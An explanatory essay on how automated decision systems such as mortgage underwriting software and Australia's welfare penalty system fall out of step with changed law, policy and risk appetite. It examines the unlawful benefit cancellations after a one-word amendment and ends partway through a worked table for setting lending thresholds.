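# Keeping automated decision systems in line with changing law, policy and risk appetite

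## What a decision system encodes, and how the standard moves away from it

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions that an official or clerk used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit or impose a penalty. At a particular date, people specify what counts as a right answer through rules, thresholds, training data and formulas. Together these form the system's encoded objective, meaning whatever its makers have built or trained it to pursue or enforce. If a parliament later amends the law, the organisation rewrites its policy, or its board decides to accept less risk, the software keeps applying the old standard until someone changes it. Its decisions may then be accurate by every measure the organisation keeps and still be unlawful, or not what the organisation now wants. In Australia, for example, a government system went on cancelling benefit payments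 after the law behind the cancellations had changed.

Researchers who try to make AI systems act as people intend face a general version of this difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes the problems of choosing a target, finding out what people want, and dealing with a target that changes over time. Keeping a loan system current is an example of the last problem. It is probably easier than keeping up with human values in general, because many of the changes are set out in dated documents.

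### Where a loan decision stores its objective

Software that decides mortgage applications relies partly on written rules, such as "if the credit score is below 620, decline". Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, had such a rule in Desktop Underwriter, the program that tells lenders whether a loan qualifies. In its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), dated 24 September, the company announced that it would remove the 620 minimum for new loan files created on or after 16 November. Engineers can find and delete a rule like that quickly. Its replacement is harder to inspect because the minimum standard now comes from the program's own assessment of credit risk, which weighs many factors at once.

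When a bank uses a statistical model, someone must first define the outcome that the model predicts, known as the target variable. For example, each lender or modeller has to decide what counts as "default". *LendNova* (2026), which describes a credit-scoring system built on language models, counts a credit card account as bad if the lender writes it off, or the borrower falls 90 days behind, within 18 months of opening. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), conventional credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days or more behind on any debt in the next two years. A cardholder who pays on time for 18 months and then stops is a good borrower under the first definition and a bad one under the second. Banks commonly used the 90-day mark long before international capital rules partly standardised it, and *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit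 risk scenarios* (2019) follows the statistician David Hand in calling the resulting split into good and bad risks "inherently arbitrary". More data will not fix a poorly chosen target, because it only helps the model capture that target more faithfully, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

Training data reflect the policies in force when they were recorded. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lent to that person, so its past lending policy determines which applicants have a recorded outcome. *Evaluation de Techniques de Traitement des Refusés pour l'Octroi de Crédit*, a French study of how to treat refused applicants, calls this an intrinsic recruitment bias. Labels that record a reviewer's judgement are affected more directly, because a change in policy can make them wrong. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in advertisement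 review at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When a new policy forbids, for example, advertisements that play on anxiety about appearance, the company's huge archive still marks many such advertisements as compliant, and correctly labelled new examples are scarce. A bank that trains a model on its underwriters' old approvals is likewise using judgements made under earlier policy.

Training also needs a loss function, a formula for how much each mistake matters. One that treats a missed default as five times worse than a lost good customer encodes a view about risk in a place few compliance officers would think to check. Reward functions play a similar role for agents that learn by trial and error. Constraints rule out some answers regardless of the score. Two US statutes, from 1970 and 1974, determine which information a credit score may use. Other constraints apply to the whole loan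 book. The Bank of England's *An FPC Response* (2022) restates a 2014 recommendation by the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's body for risks to the whole financial system, that larger lenders make no more than 15% of their new residential mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. Under such a limit, an applicant's chances depend partly on how many similar loans the bank has already made.

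The bank turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. In the notation of the French study, it lends if S(x) ≥ s, where S(x) is the estimated probability that an applicant with characteristics x will repay and s is the threshold the bank picks. Lenders want to keep the score and the threshold separate. *Comment*, a short paper on credit scoring, explains that they need to control the rate at which they decline applications, which they can't do with a model that outputs only "default" or "repay". When the two are separate, a bank can become more cautious by raising s without changing the model.

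Systems that use language models can also encode policy as instructions in ordinary prose. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that developers could put rules for working out which country's law applies into a system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each task, and give the model a legal database to query as it decides. The software that checks decisions may contain a second copy of the policy. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, describes a hypothetical mortgage case in which one model recommends rejection and another grades that recommendation against the bank's lending policy. If staff update the policy text for one model but not the other, the checker will flag correct decisions or pass wrong ones.

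### Who moves the standard

Legislatures and regulators change the law, usually in public and often slowly. The European Union adopted a new Consumer Credit Directive on 18 October 2023. According to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass national laws. They had to apply those laws from 20 November 2026, which gave lenders about three years' notice. The older directive already required lenders to assess creditworthiness. Under the new one, they may grant credit only if the result of the assessment is satisfactory, a limit that the Library of Congress (2023) singles out as new. Social networks do not count as an external source of information about the applicant, according to a European Parliament summary. The directive therefore affects both a loan system's final approval rule and its list of permitted inputs.

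An organisation's own policy can change overnight. In a notice dated Friday 28 March, *Lowest residential affordability rates since 2022* (2025), Santander told mortgage brokers that it had cut the interest rate it uses to test whether a borrower could afford a loan, in most cases by 0.75%. Full applications that arrived by 10pm on Thursday fell under the old policy, and those from 6am on Friday under the new one. Any material change made to an older application from Friday morning triggered a fresh assessment under the new policy.

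Risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that a board has decided to accept, is the least visible of the three. It may shift within a quarter, and the bank doesn't owe outsiders any notice. In the Federal Reserve's survey of senior loan officers for January 2026, many of the US banks that had tightened their business lending gave "a reduced tolerance for risk" as an important reason. *The July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (Federal Reserve, 2026) found that respondents on balance described those standards as basically unchanged. The reasons are the banks' own accounts, and a bank that is worried about the economy may give the same reason as one that has simply become less willing to take risks. A board's decision to accept less risk does not specify how far to raise s. Somebody has to work that out, without a notice in an official journal to prompt them.

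In practice the three sources are hard to separate. UK mortgage rules require each lender to have a written policy, approved by its governing body, on how it allows for future interest rates. A change in the rules may therefore reach the software only after a board has decided how to respond. A single release can also combine changes from different sources. In the changes described in its notice, Santander responded to a regulator's call for flexibility, made its own commercial choice about the size of the cut, and updated Scottish tax and student loan thresholds.

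### Why accuracy monitoring stays silent

Engineers already monitor deployed models for change, which they call drift. Data drift, also called virtual drift, is a change in P(X), the mix of applicants' details X, while the link from details to outcome holds. Concept drift, or real drift, is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for an applicant with details X. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) sets out both pairs of names. For example, a bank will see data drift if it starts advertising to students, and concept drift if a recession makes salaried applicants with the same details default more often.

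A change in the standard can alter which decisions count as correct even if the same people apply and repay at the same rates.

Suppose the bank's software decides 1,000 applications a month, and reviewers who follow the bank's manual disagree with 100 of the decisions, an error rate of 10%. Then a new affordability limit takes effect, and 50 of the applications that the software approves each month, with the reviewers' agreement, should now be refused. If nobody updates the manual, the reviewers will keep agreeing with those 50 approvals and the dashboard will still show 10%, although the error rate under the new law is 15%. The bank is tracking P(d(X) ≠ Y_old), where d(X) is the software's decision and Y_old is the verdict under the old standard. It needs to track P(d(X) ≠ Y_new), where Y_new is the verdict under the new standard, but it has no Y_new data.

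Changing the standard redefines Y and so changes P(Y | X), which is mathematically concept drift once someone has relabelled the cases under the new standard. Until then, no statistic computed from the old labels will reveal the change, and a model retrained on those labels would still learn the old standard.

Better detectors do not solve this problem. A drift detector cannot observe P(Y | X) directly, so it usually infers a change from a classifier's performance, and according to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) detectors respond only to statistically significant increases in error. In the example there is no increase. Other detectors compare recent inputs with earlier ones, and *What Changed?* (2026) shows that these miss every pure change of concept. That paper combines the two approaches in a monitor with one statistic for the inputs and one for their link to outcomes. In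 40 runs on artificial data streams, the monitor produced no false alarms, misses or wrong diagnoses. But it also assumes its labels are correct, so a new statute that alters neither the applicants nor the labels would change neither statistic. If the statute did change who applies, the monitor might raise an alarm for data drift, but the usual remedy of reweighting the sample would leave the old standard in place.

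Loan outcomes arrive late, which makes the problem worse. Under *LendNova*'s definition of default, a bank cannot classify an account as good until 18 months after it opened, and it never sees a loan outcome for an applicant it refuses.

Official guidance to US banks also gives little attention to changes in law. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators, describes monitoring as a check on whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. The list does not include changes in law. The guidance measures results against "model objectives and business use", which helps only if someone has kept the objectives up to date. It also excludes deterministic rules and generative AI, so it would cover neither the 620 cut-off nor the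 language model's instructions. The regulators do ask banks to align model development with their own policy, and to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out. That gives a careful bank grounds to watch for legal change, but the guidance is not enforceable and no supervisor will criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

A checker like the one Tempest-Walters proposes compares decisions directly with the written policy, so it does not depend on old outcomes. However, the checker can also become outdated. Tempest-Walters notes that a measure calibrated to a policy in its first year may be systematically off by the third, even if the AI model has not changed, and proposes labelling every record with the version of the policy in force.

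### The lag and its stages

The lag is the time from the date a new obligation or policy applies to the date the system's decisions follow it. It also helps to record the events before and after this period, because different people control them. Most of these events can be dated for a UK rule on mortgage affordability. In 2014 the Financial Policy Committee recommended how lenders should test affordability. Under the June 2017 version, lenders were to check whether borrowers could still pay if their rate rose to 3 percentage points above the reversion rate, the rate a mortgage moves to when its introductory deal ends. The committee later withdrew the recommendation, leaving lenders under the more flexible rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

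| Stage | What happens | UK affordability test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted | An authority or board decides on the change | 20 June 2022 |
| Rule effective | The new standard applies to decisions | 1 August 2022 |
| Mismatch noticed | Someone establishes that system and standard disagree | March 2025, when the FCA reminded lenders of their freedom |
| Interim measure in place | Staff limit the harm, for example by manual review or an overlay (an adjustment to the model's output) | Not required |
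| Corrected system live | The software's own decisions follow the new standard | 28 March 2025 at Santander; at least 85% of the market by December 2025 |
| Past decisions repaired | The organisation finds the people affected and puts things right | Not required, as lenders could lawfully keep the stricter test |

The order can vary, and in a well-run change someone notices the mismatch before the effective date. Fannie Mae could bring its lag on the 620 rule close to zero because it wrote the rule, ran the software and picked the date. UK lenders had less control. They had told the Bank of England they might need two to three months to implement changes, but they got six weeks, so a lender that started work on the day of the announcement could have finished roughly three to seven weeks late. The committee gave short notice because a longer wait might tempt buyers to postpone their applications.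 It also expected any system changes to be minor.

Software does not explain the two and a half years that followed. The withdrawal did not require lenders to act, and interest rates were rising in 2022 and 2023, which gave cautious lenders good reason to keep a large margin. The case for calling it a lag is stronger for the period after rates began to fall. FCA's *Interest rate ‘stress test’ rule* says that many firms were still adding a margin to their reversion rate and that this might be "unnecessarily restricting access to otherwise affordable mortgages". In FCA's *Mortgage Rule Review* (2025), market participants reported that lenders with updated tests could offer around £30,000 more on a typical application. The same document attributes a "cautious risk appetite across the system" to the financial crisis and says it may have shut out or delayed some buyers, so risk appetite explains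 at least part of the delay.

Lag after a relaxation is easy to overlook because it breaks no rule and causes no bad loans. It harms people who are refused, or offered too little, under a standard the lender no longer has to apply. When lag follows a tightening, loans that should not have been made stay on the bank's books, where auditors can find them and some will eventually fail. A wrongly refused applicant goes elsewhere or gives up, and the bank's data contain no sign of the error. Competition partly corrects this because a lender that loosens first wins customers, and Santander advertised that it was the first large lender to do so.

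Competition could do little in the case of VantageScore 4.0, a newer American credit score, because lenders that sell their loans to Fannie Mae or its counterpart Freddie Mac must use a score those companies accept. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), announced on 8 July 2025 that lenders would be able to use it. Four months later, both companies' selling guides still required the older Classic FICO score (Inman, *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0*, 2025). A limited rollout began on 22 April 2026, according to Freddie Mac (2026), and Fannie Mae opened the score to all its lenders on 9 September, fourteen months after the announcement (*VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026). By then Fannie Mae had updated its underwriting program and price adjustments, but manually underwritten loans still had to use the old score. In FHFA's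 *Homebuying advances into new era of credit score competition*, the US housing secretary, Scott Turner, welcomed a parallel change for government-insured mortgages as a help to creditworthy borrowers "who may have been overlooked under older systems". The number of such borrowers is hard to establish from lenders' repayment records, which do not include the people they turned away.

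## Tracing a legal change to the component that must follow it

When a law changes, an organisation has to work out which of its rules, models, thresholds and instructions must change with it, and record the answer in a legal impact assessment. Much of this work is clerical and goes faster with a traceability table, which links each obligation (a single requirement that a decision must meet) to the component that carries it out and to that component's owner and tests. Without a table, staff rely on memory and each other's assurances. Two Australian agencies did so in 2021, and from April 2022 their software unlawfully cut off people's benefits for more than two years.

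### From new wording to a decision about the software

Someone needs to be responsible for watching for changes. This person follows official journals, regulators' notices and court rulings for changes in law and regulation, and reads the minutes of the committees that set the organisation's own policy and risk appetite. They log the date each change is adopted and the date it takes effect, because the gap between them is the time available for the rest of the work.

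A lawyer then breaks the new text into obligations, writing down who must do what, under which conditions and by when. It is safest to compare the enacted wording with the old wording, because summaries tend to describe what the drafters hoped to achieve. If an official "must" refuse an application once two conditions hold, software can check the conditions and refuse. If the official "may" refuse, somebody has to decide whether to do so, and the process needs a point at which they can choose not to refuse. One law can also create several obligations, as the EU's new consumer credit rules do.

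The next step is to look up each obligation in the traceability table. An obligation often corresponds to more than one component, such as a software rule, a page of the staff manual and a standard letter. If the table lists no component, either the obligation is new and needs one, or the table is incomplete. Engineers can also use the table to trace a rule back to its source. Before they delete an odd-looking rule, they can check which law or policy it implements, and they can query any rule that has neither behind it.

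Next, someone who understands the law and someone who has read the code should judge together whether the component, as it runs today, does what the new text requires. If they can't agree, they need outside advice and a date by which they will act, whether or not the advice is final.

Reviewers most need to record their reasons when they decide that a legal change requires no change to the software. Several more people will look at a decision to alter the software during testing, approval and release, but nobody has cause to revisit a decision to leave it alone. The entry should therefore include the old and new legal wording, the component examined, why the reviewers think it still complies, their names and the date.

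### Four rows for a benefits system

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a body of law, policy and largely automated software for penalising unemployed people on benefits who miss compulsory tasks, such as job applications and appointments. It began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software, while a separate agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Contractors called providers deal with most job seekers and record missed tasks.

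Someone who misses tasks without a valid reason collects demerits and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After five demerits, and two checks on whether they can meet their requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. There they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. On the third failure the payment stops altogether, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

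DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the framework from December 2024 to June 2025. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the department had no comprehensive traceability map, and its business rules for automated penalties had no documented link to the tests in the legislation. The rows below illustrate what part of such a map could have looked like.

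| Obligation | Component | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Secretary of DEWR may cancel a payment for persistent failures without a reasonable excuse (s 42AF(2)(d)) | Step that cancels the payment when an officer records a failure | DEWR for the software, Services Australia for the decision | An officer finds no excuse but decides against cancelling. The payment continues. |
| A person has four weeks to reconnect with employment services, counted from notice of that requirement (s 42AM) | Cancellation timer | DEWR | Notice of the failure goes out on 1 March and notice to reconnect on 3 March. The payment continues until at least 31 March. |
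| A capability assessment comes before the Penalty Zone | Rule that moves people between zones | DEWR for the software, Services Australia for the assessment | A person has five demerits and an unfinished assessment. They stay in the Warning Zone. |
| Three months of meeting all requirements ends a stay in the Penalty Zone | Penalty Zone clock | DEWR | A person completes three months without a failure. They return to the Green Zone on time. |

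Each test corresponds to an error that DEWR later identified. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, describes these errors. Two errors in the Penalty Zone clock affected 1,165 people. DEWR's IT staff found the first in April 2020, but the department did not release the fixes until August and September 2023. The fixes introduced a new error that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Another 88 people entered the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete. The cancellation timer started from the wrong notice, so people lost two days.

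DEWR called several of these problems IT defects. Deloitte examined the three incidents that the department had published by then and disagreed that two of them were defects. The code was working as its designers intended, and the fault lay in how they had translated policy into system logic in 2018. Deloitte's work was advisory rather than a formal audit, and it did not independently verify everything DEWR supplied. The department later had to replace the full report to correct references and footnotes, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Still, the Ombudsman reached much the same conclusion about the gap between law and software.

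### One word in section 42AF(2)

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 deals with people in the Penalty Zone. Until 8 April 2022, its wording was that the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amending Act that commenced that day changed "must" to "may" and left the two conditions unchanged. Officers at Services Australia take these decisions on the Secretary's behalf.

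Let F mean that the person has persistently failed to meet requirements, E that they have a reasonable excuse, and A that the decision-maker judges cancellation appropriate in this person's circumstances. At the third failure, the old and new rules were:

- before the amendment: F and not E → cancel
- after the amendment: F and not E and A → cancel

The government explained in the memorandum accompanying the bill that the Secretary would be able to choose not to impose a penalty if it would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response to the person's failure". Its example was a person who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

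The agencies went on applying the old rule. An officer investigated whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if there was none, recorded the failure. The system then cancelled the payment immediately. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever included a function for exercising discretion, and according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the officers did not consider whether to exercise it either.

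The Act lets the Secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the Secretary's own, so automation did not in itself make the cancellations unlawful. The Ombudsman's guidance notes that the courts have not definitively settled whether a program can lawfully exercise a discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. The lawfulness of the cancellations did not depend on that question, because neither a person nor a program considered A.

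### How the question came up and went away

The agencies had a good opportunity to catch the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. In the covering email, DEWR described the move from "must" to "may" as added flexibility and said it did not want to change how policies or processes operated at that stage. In reply, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" to confirm the impact, and called it "critically important" to meet.

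The agencies met on 27 April, four days after that reply. DEWR then emailed to repeat that the bill was meant to support existing processes rather than change them, and that the explanatory memorandum would make this clear. DEWR added that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts, and that the agencies could reassess if any emerged. Services Australia raised no further concerns in the correspondence that the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, and could not produce a record of its reasoning. The government introduced the bill a month later.

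DEWR's policy team had instructed its legal team on the amendment. The policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new words meant. In DEWR's account, the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions". Those who drafted the discretion did not ask how the software would handle it, and the people who knew about the automation believed that nothing needed to change. DEWR acknowledged that it had given no legal consideration to the effect on automated cancellations.

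Both agencies defended making no changes by pointing to the amendment's purpose. DEWR told the Ombudsman in February 2025 that the intent was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had neither planned nor made changes to them. The explanatory memorandum gave the agencies some support, since it also reflected the expectation that processes would stay the same. The Ombudsman answered that Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever officials expected, and that their belief about the amendment's purpose had kept them from considering its wording. The lawyers should have asked more questions, because the memorandum itself referred to cases where cancellation is not appropriate.

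The Ombudsman's answer is stronger, because an officer who applies "may" as if it still read "must" gives the amendment no effect. The finding of unlawfulness is an investigator's opinion, not a court judgment, but DEWR accepted every recommendation and conceded that the 2022 changes "did not sufficiently translate" law and policy into decisions and software. The Ombudsman also acknowledged that the agencies were working fast on a large bill in which this amendment was a small part. That makes the mistake easier to understand, although Services Australia had asked the right question despite the time pressure.

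Quality checks did not catch the error afterwards. Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code matched the business rules, but nobody had rewritten the relevant rule, so the code could still pass. Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported decisions, but its staff assumed that it supported automatic cancellation. Its team for serious adverse incidents would have been unlikely to pick up the cancellations because they did not look like poor administration. A bank has the same problem when its reviewers check loans against an outdated manual.

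Agencies need to test an automated system when the law changes, as well as when they modify the system. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions recommends testing a system from the legislation upwards after each modification and monitoring it throughout its life. DEWR did not modify its system in April 2022, so a test schedule tied only to software releases would have missed the amendment.

### From the first warning to the pause

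| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect and automatic cancellations continue |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses cancellations under s 42AF(2), with no public announcement |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations under s 42AM, but 45 more people lose their payments |
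| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that the error may have affected 964 people |
| 5 and 6 March 2025 | DEWR pauses cancellations under s 42AH, for people who lose a job through their own behaviour, and payment reductions under s 42AF(2)(c) |
| June 2025 | Deloitte completes its review and DEWR begins writing to the people affected |
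| August and December 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes two reports |
| 26 October 2026 | DEWR restarts two elements of the framework |
| Early 2027 | DEWR expects to restart the rest |

Nobody noticed the mismatch for 17 months, and DEWR took almost ten more to stop the cancellations. The department took nearly six weeks just to formally request advice. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had been consulting advisers and considering drafts in that time. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when the risk first came up, but concluded that the draft advice of March 2024 gave DEWR enough to act on. By carrying on, DEWR left job seekers to bear the consequences of its legal uncertainty. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about a third came after the lawyers' first warning.

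The pause also had to be traced to the components it affected. On 24 September 2024 a DEWR official decided to stop cancellations under section 42AM, which covers people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks, but the system cancelled 45 people's payments after that. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks. Deloitte concluded that the controls at the time could not reliably prevent automated processing that conflicted with a new policy decision.

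Letters and manuals were also updated late. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Services Australia was still sending letters in February 2025, seven months after the first pause, warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation. DEWR did not publish revised provider guidelines that drew attention to the pauses until about June 2025. A traceability table that lists only software would omit these documents.

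### Who lost payments, and what they got back

The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions affecting 964 people. The 964 can appear as 9,642 in copies of the Ombudsman's first report because the mark for footnote 2 runs into it. That report's timeline and the second report both give 964.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run employment service over much of the same period. Almost a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded sign of vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. Everyone affected lost four weeks of benefit payments, which the Ombudsman described as already below the poverty line.

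DEWR reviewed each case and decided to compensate only those whose payments would have continued if someone had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, covering roughly two-thirds of the people affected, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The department's own review therefore indicates that most of these people should have kept their payments, which is evidence against the view that the amendment was never going to change anything in practice.

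The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People whom DEWR turned down, or who had further losses such as borrowing costs, had to find old records and make their case up to three years after the event. DEWR did not explain in its first letter when or why the cancellation had happened, and it left the amount people would receive out of its final letter. DEWR had reasoned that the government's compensation scheme requires an individual assessment of each person's harm. The Ombudsman replied that because the agencies had made the error, they should have invited and helped people to describe all their losses before deciding what to pay.

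DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). It changed its method in October 2026 and now uses its own records to identify people who are likely to be eligible, then invites them in batches to claim, including for non-financial loss. People who receive no invitation can still apply.

The 964 cases the Ombudsman confirmed cover only one subsection. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point (2026), an Australian news site. The Ombudsman has not endorsed this estimate, which is more than 300 times the number it confirmed, but it acknowledged concerns that section 42AM cancellations may have harmed other job seekers and asked the agencies to apply the same lessons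 to them.

### The restart

DEWR planned to bring the framework back in stages. In August, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, announced that two elements would resume on 26 October if the software changes, new guidance for decision-makers and other safeguards passed their checks (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

The October restart did happen. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* confirms that on 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported the resumption the same week. (Centrelink is the benefits service run by Services Australia.)

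Section 42AF(2), where the problem began, remains on hold. Duggan has tied its return to new arrangements for human decision-making and expects it in the first quarter of 2027. In December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million for the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers who will consider people's circumstances before any payment is reduced or cancelled. If DEWR keeps to that schedule, the system will have taken nearly five years to catch up with this one-word change in the law. The pause limited the harm after 27 months by stopping the decisions rather than correcting them.

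Some of the new work resembles the procedure the agencies lacked in 2021. DEWR and Services Australia have agreed on a protocol that sets out who does what, and whom they must consult, when the government drafts new law. DEWR is also testing and mapping the processes that can affect a person's payment.

Welfare groups doubt that this is enough. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports their complaint that the government had not shown how it had addressed the unlawful decisions. The critics, several of whom sit on DEWR's own reference group for the framework, point out in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that before the pause the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules now returning. At that volume, an error rate of just 2% would mean 1,600 wrong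 cancellations and harm more people than the section 42AF(2) error did. A published table linking each restarted provision to its component and tests would let outsiders check some of the department's assurances.

### Where a traceability table would have caught the error

DEWR had commissioned the amendment itself, so the failure was not in watching for legal changes. The best chance to catch the conflict came at the lookup, in April 2021, when Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do. The first row of the table would have shown the two agencies "may cancel" beside "cancels the payment when an officer records a failure", and no legal training is needed to see that these conflict. Instead, DEWR replied by describing what it intended, and Services Australia accepted that.

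This would have worked only if the table row quoted the statute. DEWR's policy team sincerely believed that the bill supported existing practice, and it might have entered the obligation as "more flexibility, no process change". The table would then have recorded the mistake and made it look more authoritative. That is a good reason to have a lawyer copy in the enacted words and someone from the agency that operates the process describe the component.

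The judgement about compliance could also have gone wrong. The reasonable excuse test existed before the amendment and survived it unchanged, so the discretion had to add something. But a reviewer with a long bill to review and a short deadline might have accepted an official's mistaken argument that officers already considered people's circumstances when they asked about a reasonable excuse.

A written reason would have helped later reviewers. DEWR's email after the April meeting was in effect a "no change" entry, but it relied on the bill's purpose and assigned nobody to check again. An entry in the table would have had to name the automatic cancellation step and explain why it was still lawful. An auditor reading it in 2022 could have challenged that explanation more than a year before the outside lawyers did. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the auditor would have had to choose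 that row among many.

Even a well-kept table can stop matching the code. Deloitte found that staff had repeatedly written fixes directly into the program instead of in the rules engine, where they belonged, and had left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code. In such a system, an engineer could use the table to find and correct the documented rule but leave another copy running elsewhere. Deloitte attributed part of the problem to the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget. Drawing up an accurate table for such a system requires reading the code first, which is slow and expensive.

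Some errors would look correct in the table. The law gave people four weeks to reconnect and the software waited 28 days, so a reviewer comparing the two would probably have ticked the row. But the system started counting from the wrong day. To find the error, someone had to run a case in which the two notices went out on different dates.

A traceability table also cannot make an organisation fix a gap it knows about. The 2022 Act required DEWR's Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers who use online services, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. A traceability table would have shown this obligation with an empty component cell, but DEWR already knew about the gap. It drafted the safeguards in 2022 and 2023, then postponed them after a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme that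 had caused serious harm. DEWR wanted the safeguards to match new rules for the whole government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it should have adopted a version and revised it later if necessary. The Act set no deadline. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, four and a half years after the Act commenced.

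## Changing a threshold, a rule or an overlay

Once staff have traced a change to a component, the easiest repair is often to leave the trained model alone and change how the organisation uses its output. They can move the threshold, write or delete a rule, or add an overlay, which adjusts the score after the model has produced it. None of these changes requires new training data. Santander cut its affordability rate just three weeks after the FCA's reminder in March 2025.

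Changing a threshold, a rule or an overlay is enough when the model still estimates the right quantity and only the use of the estimate has changed. If a bank's board becomes more cautious, an applicant's 8% chance of default stays the same, but the bank no longer wants to accept that risk. But if a new law forbids loans that the borrower could repay only by going without food or heating, changing the threshold isn't enough. Some people would repay such a loan on time, so the probability of default is now the wrong quantity to estimate.

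The estimate must also be accurate for the people whose decisions will change. Tightening is fairly safe in this respect, because the bank has already lent to people just inside the old threshold and knows how they repaid. Loosening brings in the kind of applicants the bank used to refuse. The FCA gave this as one reason for not forecasting arrears under the mortgage proposals it published in June 2026. Its past figures came from people who borrowed under tighter rules, and new borrowers might differ in ways those figures do not show.

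### Deriving the lending threshold

Let p be the probability that an applicant defaults, m the profit on a loan that is repaid and L the loss on one that is not. The expected profit from lending is

(1 − p)m − pL

The bank gains on average when this is above zero, which means that m must be greater than p(m + L). It should therefore lend when

p < m / (m + L)

If m is £600 and L is £5,400, the threshold is 600/6,000, or 10%. For a score that measures the chance of repayment, as in the French study of refused applicants, the equivalent threshold is s = 90%.

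Now suppose the board decides to treat every pound of loss as if it were £1.50. The bank multiplies L by a weight w of 1.5, and the threshold becomes 600/(600 + 8,100), or about 6.9%. The bank now refuses an applicant with an 8% chance of default, who would have earned it £120 on average (0.92 × £600 − 0.08 × £5,400 = £552 − £432). A board may want to see how much profit the extra caution gives up before choosing w.

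If a bank finds a threshold t of 5% in its software and nobody remembers who chose it, the bank can rearrange the formula to calculate the implied weight, w = m(1 − t)/(tL), which is about 2.1. The board can then say whether that weight reflects how much it dislikes losses.

A single m and L rarely fit every loan. On a mortgage, for example, a larger deposit reduces what the bank loses in a default, and if L fell to £2,400, the threshold would rise to 20%. The formula also works only if p is a true probability, and many scores only rank applicants from safer to riskier. If applicants with a predicted default rate of 8% actually default 12% of the time, the bank loses an average of £120 on each loan instead of earning £120.

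### From the board's statement to a setting

A board does not normally choose w. It approves a risk appetite statement, which may say only that the bank has a "low appetite" for unsecured lending losses, or may set a limit for the whole loan book. A limit is easier to work with. Suppose the board will accept a default rate of no more than 3.5% on new loans, and 1,000 people apply:

| Estimated chance of default | Applicants | Expected defaults | Default rate if the bank accepts this band and all safer ones |
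|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 4% | 250 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 6% | 150 | 9 | 3.4% |
| 8% | 120 | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 12% | 80 | 9.6 | 4.6% |

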